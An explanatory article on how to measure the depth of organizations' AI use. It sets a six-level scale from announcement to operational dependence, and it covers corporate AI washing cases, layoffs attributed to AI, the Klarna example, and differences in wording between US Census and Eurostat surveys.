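# Measuring How Deeply Organizations Use AI, and How That Differs From What They Announce

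## What separates announcing AI, using it and depending on it?

AI adoption is the uptake of artificial intelligence by companies, public agencies and other organizations. The systems range from statistical models that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments to language models, which power chatbots, draft text and write software. Governments, investors and researchers follow adoption closely because AI's expected effects on productivity and jobs depend on how organizations use it. They measure adoption with surveys, product logs, payment records, company filings and job advertisements.

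These measurements disagree widely. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) compares official statistics for 2025, in which 20% of European Union enterprises used AI, with a survey of organizations in which 88% did. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "adoption." People apply it to a company whose chief executive has announced an AI strategy, one that has bought licenses, one where a few employees have tried a chatbot, and one whose claims department could not operate for a week without its AI model.

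### Whether and how much

Economists distinguish between the extensive margin, which is whether an organization or worker uses a technology at all, and the intensive margin, which is how much those who use it do so. An adoption rate, the share of organizations or workers that meet some stated minimum test of use, describes only the extensive margin. Depth describes the intensive margin, meaning how much of an organization's work runs through AI, in how many functions, how often, and with how much delegated to it. Total use is the product of the two. If an industry's firms are all the same size, 80% of them use a technology, and those users make an average of 10% of their output with it, the technology accounts for 8% of the industry's output.

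Use of a technology within an organization (the intensive margin) can take many years to grow. *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) measured how long 30 randomly chosen large American railroads each took to go from 10% diesel locomotives to 90%. The average was nine years, though six railroads took only three or four and three took fourteen or more. A survey asking each railroad whether it used diesels would have recorded the same "yes" at 10% as at 90%.

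Mansfield could measure a railroad's adoption of diesel locomotives against a natural ceiling that students of AI lack. If a railroad owned N steam locomotives and one diesel replaced r of them, it needed only N/r diesels, so its progress at any date was the share of that number it already owned. Nobody can list every use a law firm might have for AI, and the list grows as the models improve. Even for locomotives the measure was rough. Mansfield pointed out that it counted ownership rather than use, and that the differences between railroads were smaller, but still present, in figures for actual freight service.

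In *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, Battisti and Stoneman (2003) later found the same lag with computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. Many years after the first firms bought them, the tools could still account for only a small part of the industry's output even when most firms had them. As the tools spread, use within firms consistently lagged behind adoption across firms, so the number of firms using them was a poor measure of how much production relied on them.

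### Six levels

A finer scale than "adopter" and "non-adopter" needs levels that an outsider with the right records could check. Six such levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What is true of the organization | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | It says in public that it uses AI or will | A dated statement in a filing, press release or call with investors |
| Access | Its staff or software can reach an AI system | A paid license in force, or a contract for an API, the interface through which a firm's own software calls a model |
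| Use | Someone there has worked with it | At least one intentional action in the past 28 days |
| Regular use | The same people keep coming back | Activity in at least nine of the past twelve weeks |
| Integration | A business process works differently because AI is part of it | The written procedure or the software sends cases through an AI step by default |
| Operational dependence | It would lose output without AI | Output falls over a stated time with the AI off and the fallbacks running |

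The thresholds for use and regular use are those Microsoft applies to its Copilot assistant, as described in *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026). They are conventions, and lenient enough that an employee who asks an assistant two trivial questions every week meets both. Young complains that a usage dashboard cannot distinguish this employee from a colleague whose whole job has changed around the tool, and proposes a five-stage scheme to separate them, though its cut-offs have not yet been tested against real outcomes. Evidence of integration has to come from the process, not the person. *The Agentic Economy* similarly defines a firm as using AI when it applies it in at least one function, and as integrating AI when it builds it into recurring processes.

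Another scale comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade large American companies on the AI passages in their annual reports. The grades run from 1 (no sign of current adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and financial performance, and deep in operations across the business). For 2025, 11% of the companies scored a 5 and another 10% scored a 4. The scale is useful for telling integration from talk, since American law forbids materially misleading statements in those reports. But it still relies on what companies write about themselves, and a 5 does not establish dependence, because a company can put AI at the center of its strategy and keep every means of working without it.

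The table runs from weaker to stronger evidence of reliance, but organizations don't have to follow that order. Employees often try a chatbot on a personal account before their employer has bought anything. A bank may reach integration, and perhaps dependence, by installing payment software that already contains a fraud model, without announcing anything or buying chatbot licenses. Organizations also move back down when they cancel a contract or let a pilot lapse.

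### Why announcements and purchases can run ahead of use

Sociologists have studied organizations that adopt a policy to satisfy outsiders but change little about how they work. They call this kind of adoption symbolic, and the gap between policy and practice decoupling. Some of the clearest measurements concern executive pay. US companies adopted long-term incentive plans because investors wanted chief executives' pay tied to long-term results. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted such a plan and then made little or no use of it. This was especially common at firms with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later adopters seemed to want legitimacy.

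Shareholders responded favorably even to plans that companies did not carry out. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) compared 95 plans that companies carried out with 102 that they did not. Over the two days ending when the news was mailed to shareholders, stock returns beat expectations by an average of 1.85 percentage points for the real plans and 2.13 for the empty ones. The gain was 2.83 points for empty plans that came with an explanation about aligning executives with shareholders, and 1.37 for empty plans without one. Companies that adopted a plan only symbolically were also less likely to go on to strengthen their boards, so the symbolic plan took the place of other reforms. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* examined a second case, stock buyback programs that some large firms formally adopted but did not carry out.

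The mechanism in the pay studies also applies to AI announcements. When outsiders reward an announcement but cannot see the work behind it, the announcement is weak evidence of that work. The pay studies suggest that it is weaker still from a firm that joins the trend late. They do not estimate how many AI announcements are hollow, and customers may notice a missing product sooner than shareholders notice a missing stock grant.

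Purchase figures can mislead even when no firm is exaggerating its use of a technology. In *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) plotted the cumulative number of firms that had acquired a technology by each date and the number that had deployed it. They called the distance between the two curves the assimilation gap. The gap was very large for computer-aided software engineering tools, which automate parts of program design. It was moderate, though still significant, for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages.

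Two properties make a technology prone to a gap between purchase and deployment. The first is increasing returns to adoption, where a product becomes more valuable as others adopt it, giving firms a reason to buy early. The second is a knowledge barrier, which delays deployment because firms must learn a great deal before the product works. Fichman and Kemerer therefore warned against concluding from sales data that a technology will be widely used, and advised researchers to record the dates of both purchase and deployment.

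This account only partly fits chatbots. Typing a question takes hardly any training, so the delay between license and first use can be short. The longer delay probably comes later, between regular use and integration. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, is consistent with this. Firms with access to the same system adopted it at different times, and their workers differed in how intensively they used it. To change production, a firm still had to find worthwhile uses, get its staff to adopt them and fit the tool into existing workflows.

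### What it means to depend on AI

Operational dependence is the output an organization would lose, over a stated time, if its AI were withdrawn and it fell back on its alternatives. As a share of normal output it is

D(T) = 1 − (output over time T with the AI off and fallbacks running) ÷ (output over time T with the AI on).

A result of 0 means that losing the AI would not affect the organization's work, and a result of 1 means that work would stop. Dependence is a matter of degree, so analysts should state the threshold they chose for calling a firm "dependent." They can sometimes measure the effect of losing the AI after an outage or a canceled contract, but more often they have to estimate it.

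The definition closely resembles an idea in financial regulation. British rules require banks and insurers to identify their important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each (the most disruption it may suffer), and show that they can stay within it. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, extends those rules to AI and sorts AI systems by how critical the service is and how easily the firm could replace the system. An accurate, fair and well-documented model can still be the only way a firm has to perform an essential service.

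An organization can use AI heavily without depending on it. Suppose that every consultant in a firm drafts with a language model all day. If the model disappeared, within an hour they would be writing as they did before, somewhat more slowly. An organization can also depend on AI that barely appears in its usage logs. Suppose that a bank runs one automated fraud check on each payment, which takes a fraction of a second and which no employee ever sees. If the bank is not allowed to release unchecked payments, and its analysts can review only 2% of the daily volume by hand, then losing the model stops the other 98%. An older rule-based filter that the bank could switch on in ten minutes would remove most of this dependence without changing the bank's use of AI.

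So the definition of dependence relies heavily on the fallback, which has to exist now. *AI Debris (2026)* describes how, after an organization automates a task, experienced staff can leave and take unwritten knowledge with them, while those who remain trust their own judgment less. The old capability may not come back once the system is gone, though managers often assume it will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organization can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still have no workable way to do without it. Independent backups, retained experts and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make doing without the system less disruptive.

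The withdrawal test misses one kind of exposure. Shelby describes models that degrade silently because the incoming data shift or the supplier changes the model. The system still answers promptly, but more of its answers are wrong. D(T) measures the loss when a model is removed, so the harm from a faulty model that stays in use needs a separate estimate.

### Three firms that all say yes

Three invented firms receive a survey that asks whether they use AI, and all three answer yes.

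One example is an architecture practice with 40 staff, four of whom occasionally ask a chatbot a question. The practice uses AI but doesn't depend on it, because losing the chatbot for a week would have no measurable effect.

Another is a marketing agency that uses AI regularly but depends on it only a little. Half of its 200 staff draft with a language model every day. Without it, a day's work would take those 100 people nine hours instead of eight. Over a week, they would produce about 11% less, and the agency as a whole about 6% less.

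The last is an insurer that decides 1,000 claims a day. A model settles 800 of them and staff settle the other 200. If the model is unavailable for a week, the insurer can bring back ten former claims handlers from other departments, and each can decide ten claims a day. Together with the existing staff, they can decide 300 claims a day, a loss of 70%. If the insurer could bring back 60 trained handlers instead of ten, it would decide 800 a day and lose only 20%, even though it normally uses the model just as much.

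The insurer's result also depends on the stated time. It may lose almost nothing in a one-hour outage, since claims can wait in a queue until the evening. Over a year it could hire and train new handlers, and the loss would shrink again.

The survey records an adoption rate of 100%. The marketing agency ranks far ahead by number of active users, and the insurer might rank last because only a handful of its employees ever log in to the claims model.

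### The application as the unit

The invented firms are easy to place because each has a single AI system. Real organizations have many, at different levels, and Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that research should therefore count applications instead of firms. An application is a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within an organization. A researcher can ask whether a firm built or bought a particular application, but the question has no good answer for the firm as a whole, which has usually done both. A firm-level figure averages over applications the researcher never sees, and counts a purchased email assistant as much as a core production process rebuilt around AI.

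Castellacci classifies applications along four dimensions: whether the use is new only to the firm or new to its market, whether the firm developed the system or acquired it, whether the aim is efficiency, sales or the search for new knowledge, and whether the technology is analytical, perceptual or generative. The combinations give 36 types. Novelty and sourcing alone give four:

- adoption, a bought system in an established use;
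- co-invention, a bought system in a use without precedent in the market;
- internalisation, an in-house version of something already on sale;
- AI innovation, an in-house system in an unprecedented use.

The consulting firm KPMG shows why two categories were too few. It bought an assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. KPMG trained no model, but competitors can't buy the same system because its value comes from KPMG's records.

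Inventories of this kind already exist in government. The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI applications, whereas a survey of organizations would record only one yes per agency. Among the 44% of entries that state where the system came from, agencies bought 37%, built 36% in-house and combined the two for the rest.

There is a strong case for using the application as the unit of measurement, although Castellacci gives the mixing of unlike applications as only one possible reason adoption estimates vary, alongside differences in definitions, samples and dates. The typology also doesn't record how deeply an organization uses each application. A law firm's subscription to a contract-review tool is the same type whether its lawyers open the tool twice a year or send every contract through it. Each application therefore needs a level from the table as well as a type.

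Averaging levels across a firm's applications can hide the one it depends on most. Suppose the insurer also has an email assistant in regular use and a recruitment tool that nobody has opened since the purchase. The average of the three would put the company somewhere in the middle of the table, even though losing the claims model could stop the business. An analyst also cannot simply add up the losses from withdrawing each application alone, because several applications may call the same supplier's model and fail together, and the ten former claims handlers cannot cover for all of them at once.

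## Why do organizations claim more AI, or less, than they use?

Anyone placing a company's applications on the six-level scale usually has to start from the company's own account of them. Companies have reasons to overstate or hide their use of AI, and one company may do both with different audiences.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Exaggerating AI use is easy, since a sentence in an annual report takes minutes to write, while rebuilding a claims department around a model can take years. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) blames exaggeration on competitive pressure to look technologically advanced. Chief executives also pass this pressure on to their staff. According to Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray*, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify told employees in March 2025 that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation." Managers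 there had to show that software could not do a job before hiring a person for it. Employees under such a rule have a reason to look busy with AI, which can inflate usage counts.

Organizations also have reasons to disclose less AI than they use. A bank that says a model helps decide loan applications invites questions from regulators about bias and from customers about their data. A publisher of AI-written text may have trouble claiming copyright in it. A company that has found a profitable use may not want competitors to copy it. Staff and customers can also object. In April 2025, the language-learning company Duolingo declared itself "AI-first" and planned to stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users protested, and within weeks its chief executive reassured people that AI would not replace its employees.

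The pressure on organizations has probably shifted from hiding AI use toward claiming it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, suggests that firms and workers may at first have underreported generative AI use because companies were worried about security, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. If so, reported adoption has risen since 2023 partly because people are more willing to say they use AI.

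Workers also hide AI use from employers. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, and about half were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Some feared that it made them look replaceable. An employer who doesn't know about this use can honestly deny using AI. Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys of firms and of workers, since executives now report high adoption. But an executive who correctly reports that the firm uses AI may still have little idea how much work goes through employees' personal accounts.

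### What investigators found

AI washing means making false or exaggerated public claims about an organization's use of AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first such cases in March 2024. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, had claimed for years to use machine learning on clients' data to choose investments, which it could not do. It also found that Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

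The case against Presto Automation is more instructive because Presto had a working product, a system that took drive-through orders for restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) recounts that every unit deployed before September 2022 ran on another company's technology, which Presto described as its own. Presto then began installing its own version and told investors that this version eliminated human order taking. In fact, the software turned speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto piloted from June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

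Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. One executive complained internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work." A restaurant chain that bought the system could have reported in a survey, in good faith, that AI took its orders. A supplier's false claim can therefore distort adoption figures even when its customers don't exaggerate.

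In a federal indictment, prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors the app could make purchases "without human intervention" when its automation rate was effectively zero (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly completed the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $42 million, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). He pleaded not guilty, and the allegations have not been proven. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement.

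Several cases from 2026 have less to do with whether anyone used AI:

- In April, prosecutors accused two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business automation, of inventing "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue, as Carrier Management (2026) reported.
- In May, the SEC accused a Texas man of raising about $12.3 million with false promises that included AI trading bots, according to CoinGeek.
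- In August, the start-up GenesisAI settled charges over its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, described in the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). The SEC complaint adds that its advertised partnerships were only non-binding memoranda.

The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). SEC attorneys are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

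These cases don't show how common exaggeration is. Authorities pick cases they think they can prove, and most of the defendants were selling AI or investments rather than describing how an established business ran. A manufacturer that calls a small pilot an "AI transformation" may mislead readers without breaking any law.

### Comparing talk with hiring and patents

To look for this milder exaggeration, researchers compare what many companies say with what they do. Companies are saying more about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their 10-K filings, the annual reports that American public companies submit to the SEC, rose from about 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* reports that sentences about AI on earnings calls, where executives discuss quarterly results with investors, increased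 more than fivefold after the release of ChatGPT.

Many of these sentences concern risks or plans. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) separately counted statements in corporate filings that described AI already in operation. These statements increased between 2017 and 2025, but their share fell because AI disclosure as a whole grew faster. Suppose a company writes eight sentences about AI one year, four of them about systems in operation, and 32 a few years later, eight of them about systems in operation. Counting every mention will show a fourfold increase, though the company has only doubled what it says about actual use. An analyst who tracks only the share will see it drop from half to a quarter and may wrongly conclude that use fell.

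*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared how much US public companies talked about AI on earnings calls from 2016 to 2024 with their AI staffing, measured from employees' résumés. Companies that talked more about AI did not go on to build a larger AI workforce, even over several years. Staffing predicted the number and influence of a company's later AI patents, but talk did not. Investors rewarded talk in the short run, but the gain later reversed. The reward may already have faded. Emerging Europe cites a count by the data company FactSet in which "AI" came up on a record 331 earnings calls in one autumn, and the companies that mentioned it gained less in the market than those that did not.

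Li's result is good evidence that talk does not forecast AI development, but weaker evidence that it does not forecast use. A law firm that buys a contract-review tool and runs every contract through it may never hire an AI specialist or file a patent, so its talk about AI would look empty by these measures. This problem has probably grown since 2022, because companies can now subscribe to capable models.

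Automated detectors can make the same mistake. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a manufacturer that said it had deployed AI defect detection on all 12 of its production lines and cut quality-control costs by 43%. The detector labeled this probable AI washing. The company had no recent AI patents, no AI job advertisements and little research spending, and its own video showed a person inspecting parts that the system had flagged. But a factory can buy such a system without inventing anything, and "fully deployed" does not mean that nobody checks the flagged parts. The evidence is a reason to ask the company about its inspectors, but it is far from enough to show that the claim was false.

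Companies can also adapt to being measured. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese firms, points out that a company can write cautiously in its reports and exaggerate in slides and promotional graphics, where a word count will not detect it.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

AI gives an employer a more flattering explanation for job cuts than weak sales or earlier overhiring. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints (The Daily Upside, 2026). Investors often respond well to this explanation, according to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026).

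A company's explanation can also change within days. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. The same week, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now at least," and attributed them to culture.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. The Biggish's *AI-washing* reports that employers cited AI for more than 50,000 US layoffs in 2025, under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million cuts Challenger recorded that year. The tally relies on employers' explanations, so it includes any exaggeration in them. The research company Forrester's own estimate, reported by The Daily Upside, is that AI and automation together eliminated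 fewer than 100,000 jobs in 2025. That figure neither confirms nor contradicts Challenger's, because it is an upper limit and covers other automation.

Layoff counts can also miss real substitution because, as the software vendor PitchGrade notes, an employer may leave vacancies unfilled or end contracts with outside workers. Fortune (2026) describes research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Such evidence does not rely on what employers say, but it cannot confirm any one company's explanation.

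To check a company's claim that AI led to job cuts, an outsider would need to know how many people the company would have employed without AI. Nobody observes that number, and the company may not know it either. TechSpot also discusses employers that cut jobs in anticipation of what AI will do. Such an employer can sincerely attribute the cuts to AI even if the system doesn't exist.

When a company attributes layoffs to AI, whether that explanation is true affects how much its operations depend on AI. If a model took over the work, the company has lost staff who could have stepped in when the model failed. If the company cut jobs because it was short of money, it may have little AI to depend on. Headcount falls in both cases, so better evidence is whether the company later handles as much work as before, and whether it quietly rehires or spends more on contractors.

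### Klarna's customer service

The Swedish payments company Klarna shows how such a claim can develop. In a February 2024 press release, it reported that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. It also said customers finished in under two minutes, down from eleven.

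The figure of 700 came from converting chats into staff time, not from counting people who had left. Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside contractors, so nobody could confirm the figure from its own payroll. Chats also differ in difficulty, and a model that handles the easiest two-thirds does less than two-thirds of the work.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many headlines treated this as the end of the experiment. It settled on a mixed service, with AI handling most chats and people available to customers who wanted them. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. If the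 company's figures are right, its use of AI grew while it was adding human staff, but any new staff who could take over the assistant's chats would make Klarna less dependent on it.

### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

The most quoted figure on disappointing results from corporate AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report said that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. News coverage often shortened this to "95% of AI pilots fail."

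The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They counted a specialized tool as successfully implemented if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. About 60% of organizations had evaluated such tools, 20% had piloted them, and 5% had successfully implemented them. The 5% is a share of all the organizations; among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded. The report's figure for successful implementation of general-purpose chatbots was about 40%.

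Another weakness is that conference attendees are not a random sample of companies. The researchers also relied on what people told them instead of company accounts, and they looked for returns about six months after a pilot, which is early for a project that requires a company to reorganize its work. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends systems of that general kind. Young notes that the report is preliminary and that descriptions of its method differ, and treats the 95% only as a rough indication that many projects disappoint.

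Even a sound estimate of this kind would not measure how much a company uses AI. If AI saves a company $2 million a year but the company's costs routinely rise or fall by $20 million for other reasons, its accountants will find no effect on profit that they can attribute to AI. Employees may also use the time they save to do better work or finish earlier. And if every insurer automates its claims, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Each insurer would then be no more profitable than before, even though it could not operate normally without its model.

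The NANDA report itself contains evidence of widespread use. Only about 40% of the companies had bought a subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% reported regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs. Figures on abandoned projects come closer to measuring a retreat from AI. Young cites an S&P Global Market Intelligence finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in one year. But a company that abandons most of its AI projects can still come to depend on one it keeps.

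### What makes an announcement checkable

An announcement is useful to an outsider when it names a process, the volume of work that goes through AI, a date, and a change in cost or staffing, because each detail can be compared with other records. "We are embedding AI across our operations" includes none of these details and could describe any of the six levels.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example announces that since March 1 a model has settled 800 of its 1,000 daily claims, and that its claims staff has fallen from 100 to 20. These figures are consistent, because each handler can decide ten claims a day, so 20 people could handle the remaining 200. But if job records show 90 handlers still at work in June, the model may only draft decisions that people then make, or the company may have announced a plan as though it had already happened.

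The staffing figure has to include contractors and suppliers' employees, because such workers were behind Presto's system and, prosecutors say, Nate's. The volume also needs a definition, because "95% automated" could mean that no person helped with 95% of the orders, or that nobody *in the restaurant* did.

Precise claims are easier to test, but they can still be false. Presto gave investors precise percentages, and Saniger allegedly did too. But a precise falsehood is easier to prosecute than a vague boast, and Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. A specific statement in a regulatory filing therefore deserves more weight than a slogan on a website. The same legal risk may lead honest companies to stay vague, so missing numbers don't prove that there is no AI behind an announcement.

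Even a vague announcement shows when a company wanted outsiders to associate it with AI. It often also names the supplier or department involved, so an analyst knows whose contracts, job advertisements or service records to check next.

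## What do national business surveys count, and why do they disagree?

National statistical offices ask many thousands of businesses the same question and promise to keep the answers confidential, whereas a company writing an announcement chooses its own words and audience. Survey results still differ widely. Allen cites a comparison of 16 US surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. By the end of 2025, three careful US surveys put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%.

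### How the Census Bureau asks

The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses about sales, staffing and, since September 2023, AI. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks. After a year, the bureau replaces every business in the sample. The survey covers employers of all sizes, but leaves out farms, government, religious organizations and self-employed people without employees.

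The AI question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, and businesses can answer yes, no or "do not know." The published rate is the number of yes answers divided by all answers, including "do not know." If 18 businesses in 100 say yes, 71 say no and 11 do not know, the rate is 18%. Without the "do not know" answers, it would be 20%.

Answering is voluntary, and according to Allen about 20,000 businesses responded to each of the last four surveys of 2025, roughly one in ten of those asked. With a simple random sample of that size, the 18% estimate would be within about half a point of the true figure nine times out of ten. The bigger worry is that the 90% who didn't respond may differ from those who did. The bureau adjusts its weights for differences in response by state, industry and size, but its top size group starts at 20 employees, so a firm with 30 staff can be used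 to represent a firm with 3,000 that didn't respond. The weights also can't correct for the possibility that businesses using AI are more or less likely to answer online surveys. If 15% of businesses used AI and they were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the survey would report 26%.

### Three wordings, three series

The Census Bureau has changed the question twice, so its figures form three series.

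| Wording | When the bureau used it | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "producing goods or services" | September 2023 to October 2025 | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| AI in "any of its business functions" | November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | From October 19, 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The starting figure of 3.7% comes from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Yu and colleagues give the 10% figure and show that growth sped up under the original wording, from 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 to 4.0 points in the following year. The later figures come from a table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a health care consultancy.

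The original question covered only the use of AI in producing goods and services, not simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements should have answered no to that question, but should answer yes under the November 2025 wording.

An analyst cannot join the two series by multiplying the old one by a constant, because the new wording raised some rates far more than others. Allen's figures imply that the rate more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, while in professional services it rose from about 23% to 33%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026.

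Asking US firms whether they use AI in any business function, rather than in producing goods or services, raised the share reporting AI use by at most seven percentage points. By autumn 2025, about 10% already reported using AI under the old wording, compared with 17% under the new one. Researchers sometimes compare the 17% with an earlier 7%, which makes the effect look like ten points. Castellacci, for example, credits Bick and co-authors with finding 7% and 17% under the two wordings, but their St. Louis Fed summary, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), dates the 7% to the first quarter of 2025.

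Some of those seven points may be real growth. A government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, and at the previous year's pace, adoption would have risen by about half a point in that time. The researchers fairly call the change a natural experiment, but it was not randomized. The bureau switched everyone to the new wording at once, rather than giving half of a panel the old wording and the other half the new wording in the same two weeks.

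### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Census Bureau changed its survey question the next month. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces the new text in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and it includes the phrase "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI." The examples in the question also changed, from technical terms such as machine learning and natural language processing in November 2025 to tasks such as forecasting, coding and customer service.

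IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that, after the renaming, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used it. The share was 10% to 11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has established the cause. The new name could well confuse people, since "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A business that subscribes to a chatbot may doubt that the term applies. The new examples could also have changed some answers. The yearly sample replacement is a less likely cause because it took place in July, 12 weeks before the renaming.

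The new name has not obviously lowered the share answering yes so far. In the first two panels to see it, 21.8% and 22.4% had said yes when they last answered, in July and August. Twelve weeks later, under the new name, those rates were 2.4 and 2.6 points higher. In the first half of 2026, when the wording did not change, panels gained between 0.2 and 2.4 points over the same length of time. However, real adoption may have sped up enough to hide a drop caused by the new name, and this comparison covers only two panels.

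### Rates by firm size

Willison used the bureau's files to calculate the latest rates by size that avoid the renaming. Each rate is an average of the six surveys ending October 4, 2026, which together cover every panel once.

| Employees | Businesses using AI in any function |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

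Adoption barely varies with size among firms with fewer than 50 staff, then rises with size. It is also easier for a large firm to count as an AI user. A firm with thirty departments can answer yes if one of them used AI once in two weeks, whereas a yes from a three-person firm may mean that a third of the staff used it.

Short-run changes in adoption within a firm-size group can be misleading. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart of Census data in which adoption among the largest firms seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%, and people read it as a sign that big companies were giving up on AI. A year later the rate for the same size group was 40.7%. New question wording accounts for much of that difference, but the rate also rose by about ten points between February and October 2026, when the question did not change.

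### Europe's list of technologies

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey that depends less on how respondents define AI. It lists eight technologies, including speech recognition, machine learning for data analysis, text generation and autonomous robots, and counts a firm as a user if it uses at least one. The 2025 round covered 157,000 firms with ten or more employees. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that the share of EU firms using AI was 8% in 2021, about the same in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Eurostat added the eighth technology, the generation of pictures, video and sound, only in 2025, so the longer list may account for a little of that year's increase.

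National rates vary widely around the EU average. In 2025, more than 35% of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, compared with 26% in Germany and fewer than 10% in Poland, Greece, Bulgaria and Romania.

Eurostat's survey also provides better evidence on the effect of wording than the American survey's change of wording does. It asks firms that use AI what they use it for, so it measures both use for any purpose and use in production, for the same firms in the same quarter. In the EU, 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, a fifth of the share that used it for any purpose. Bick and colleagues applied the European relationship between the two measures to the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and projected that 34% used it for some purpose.

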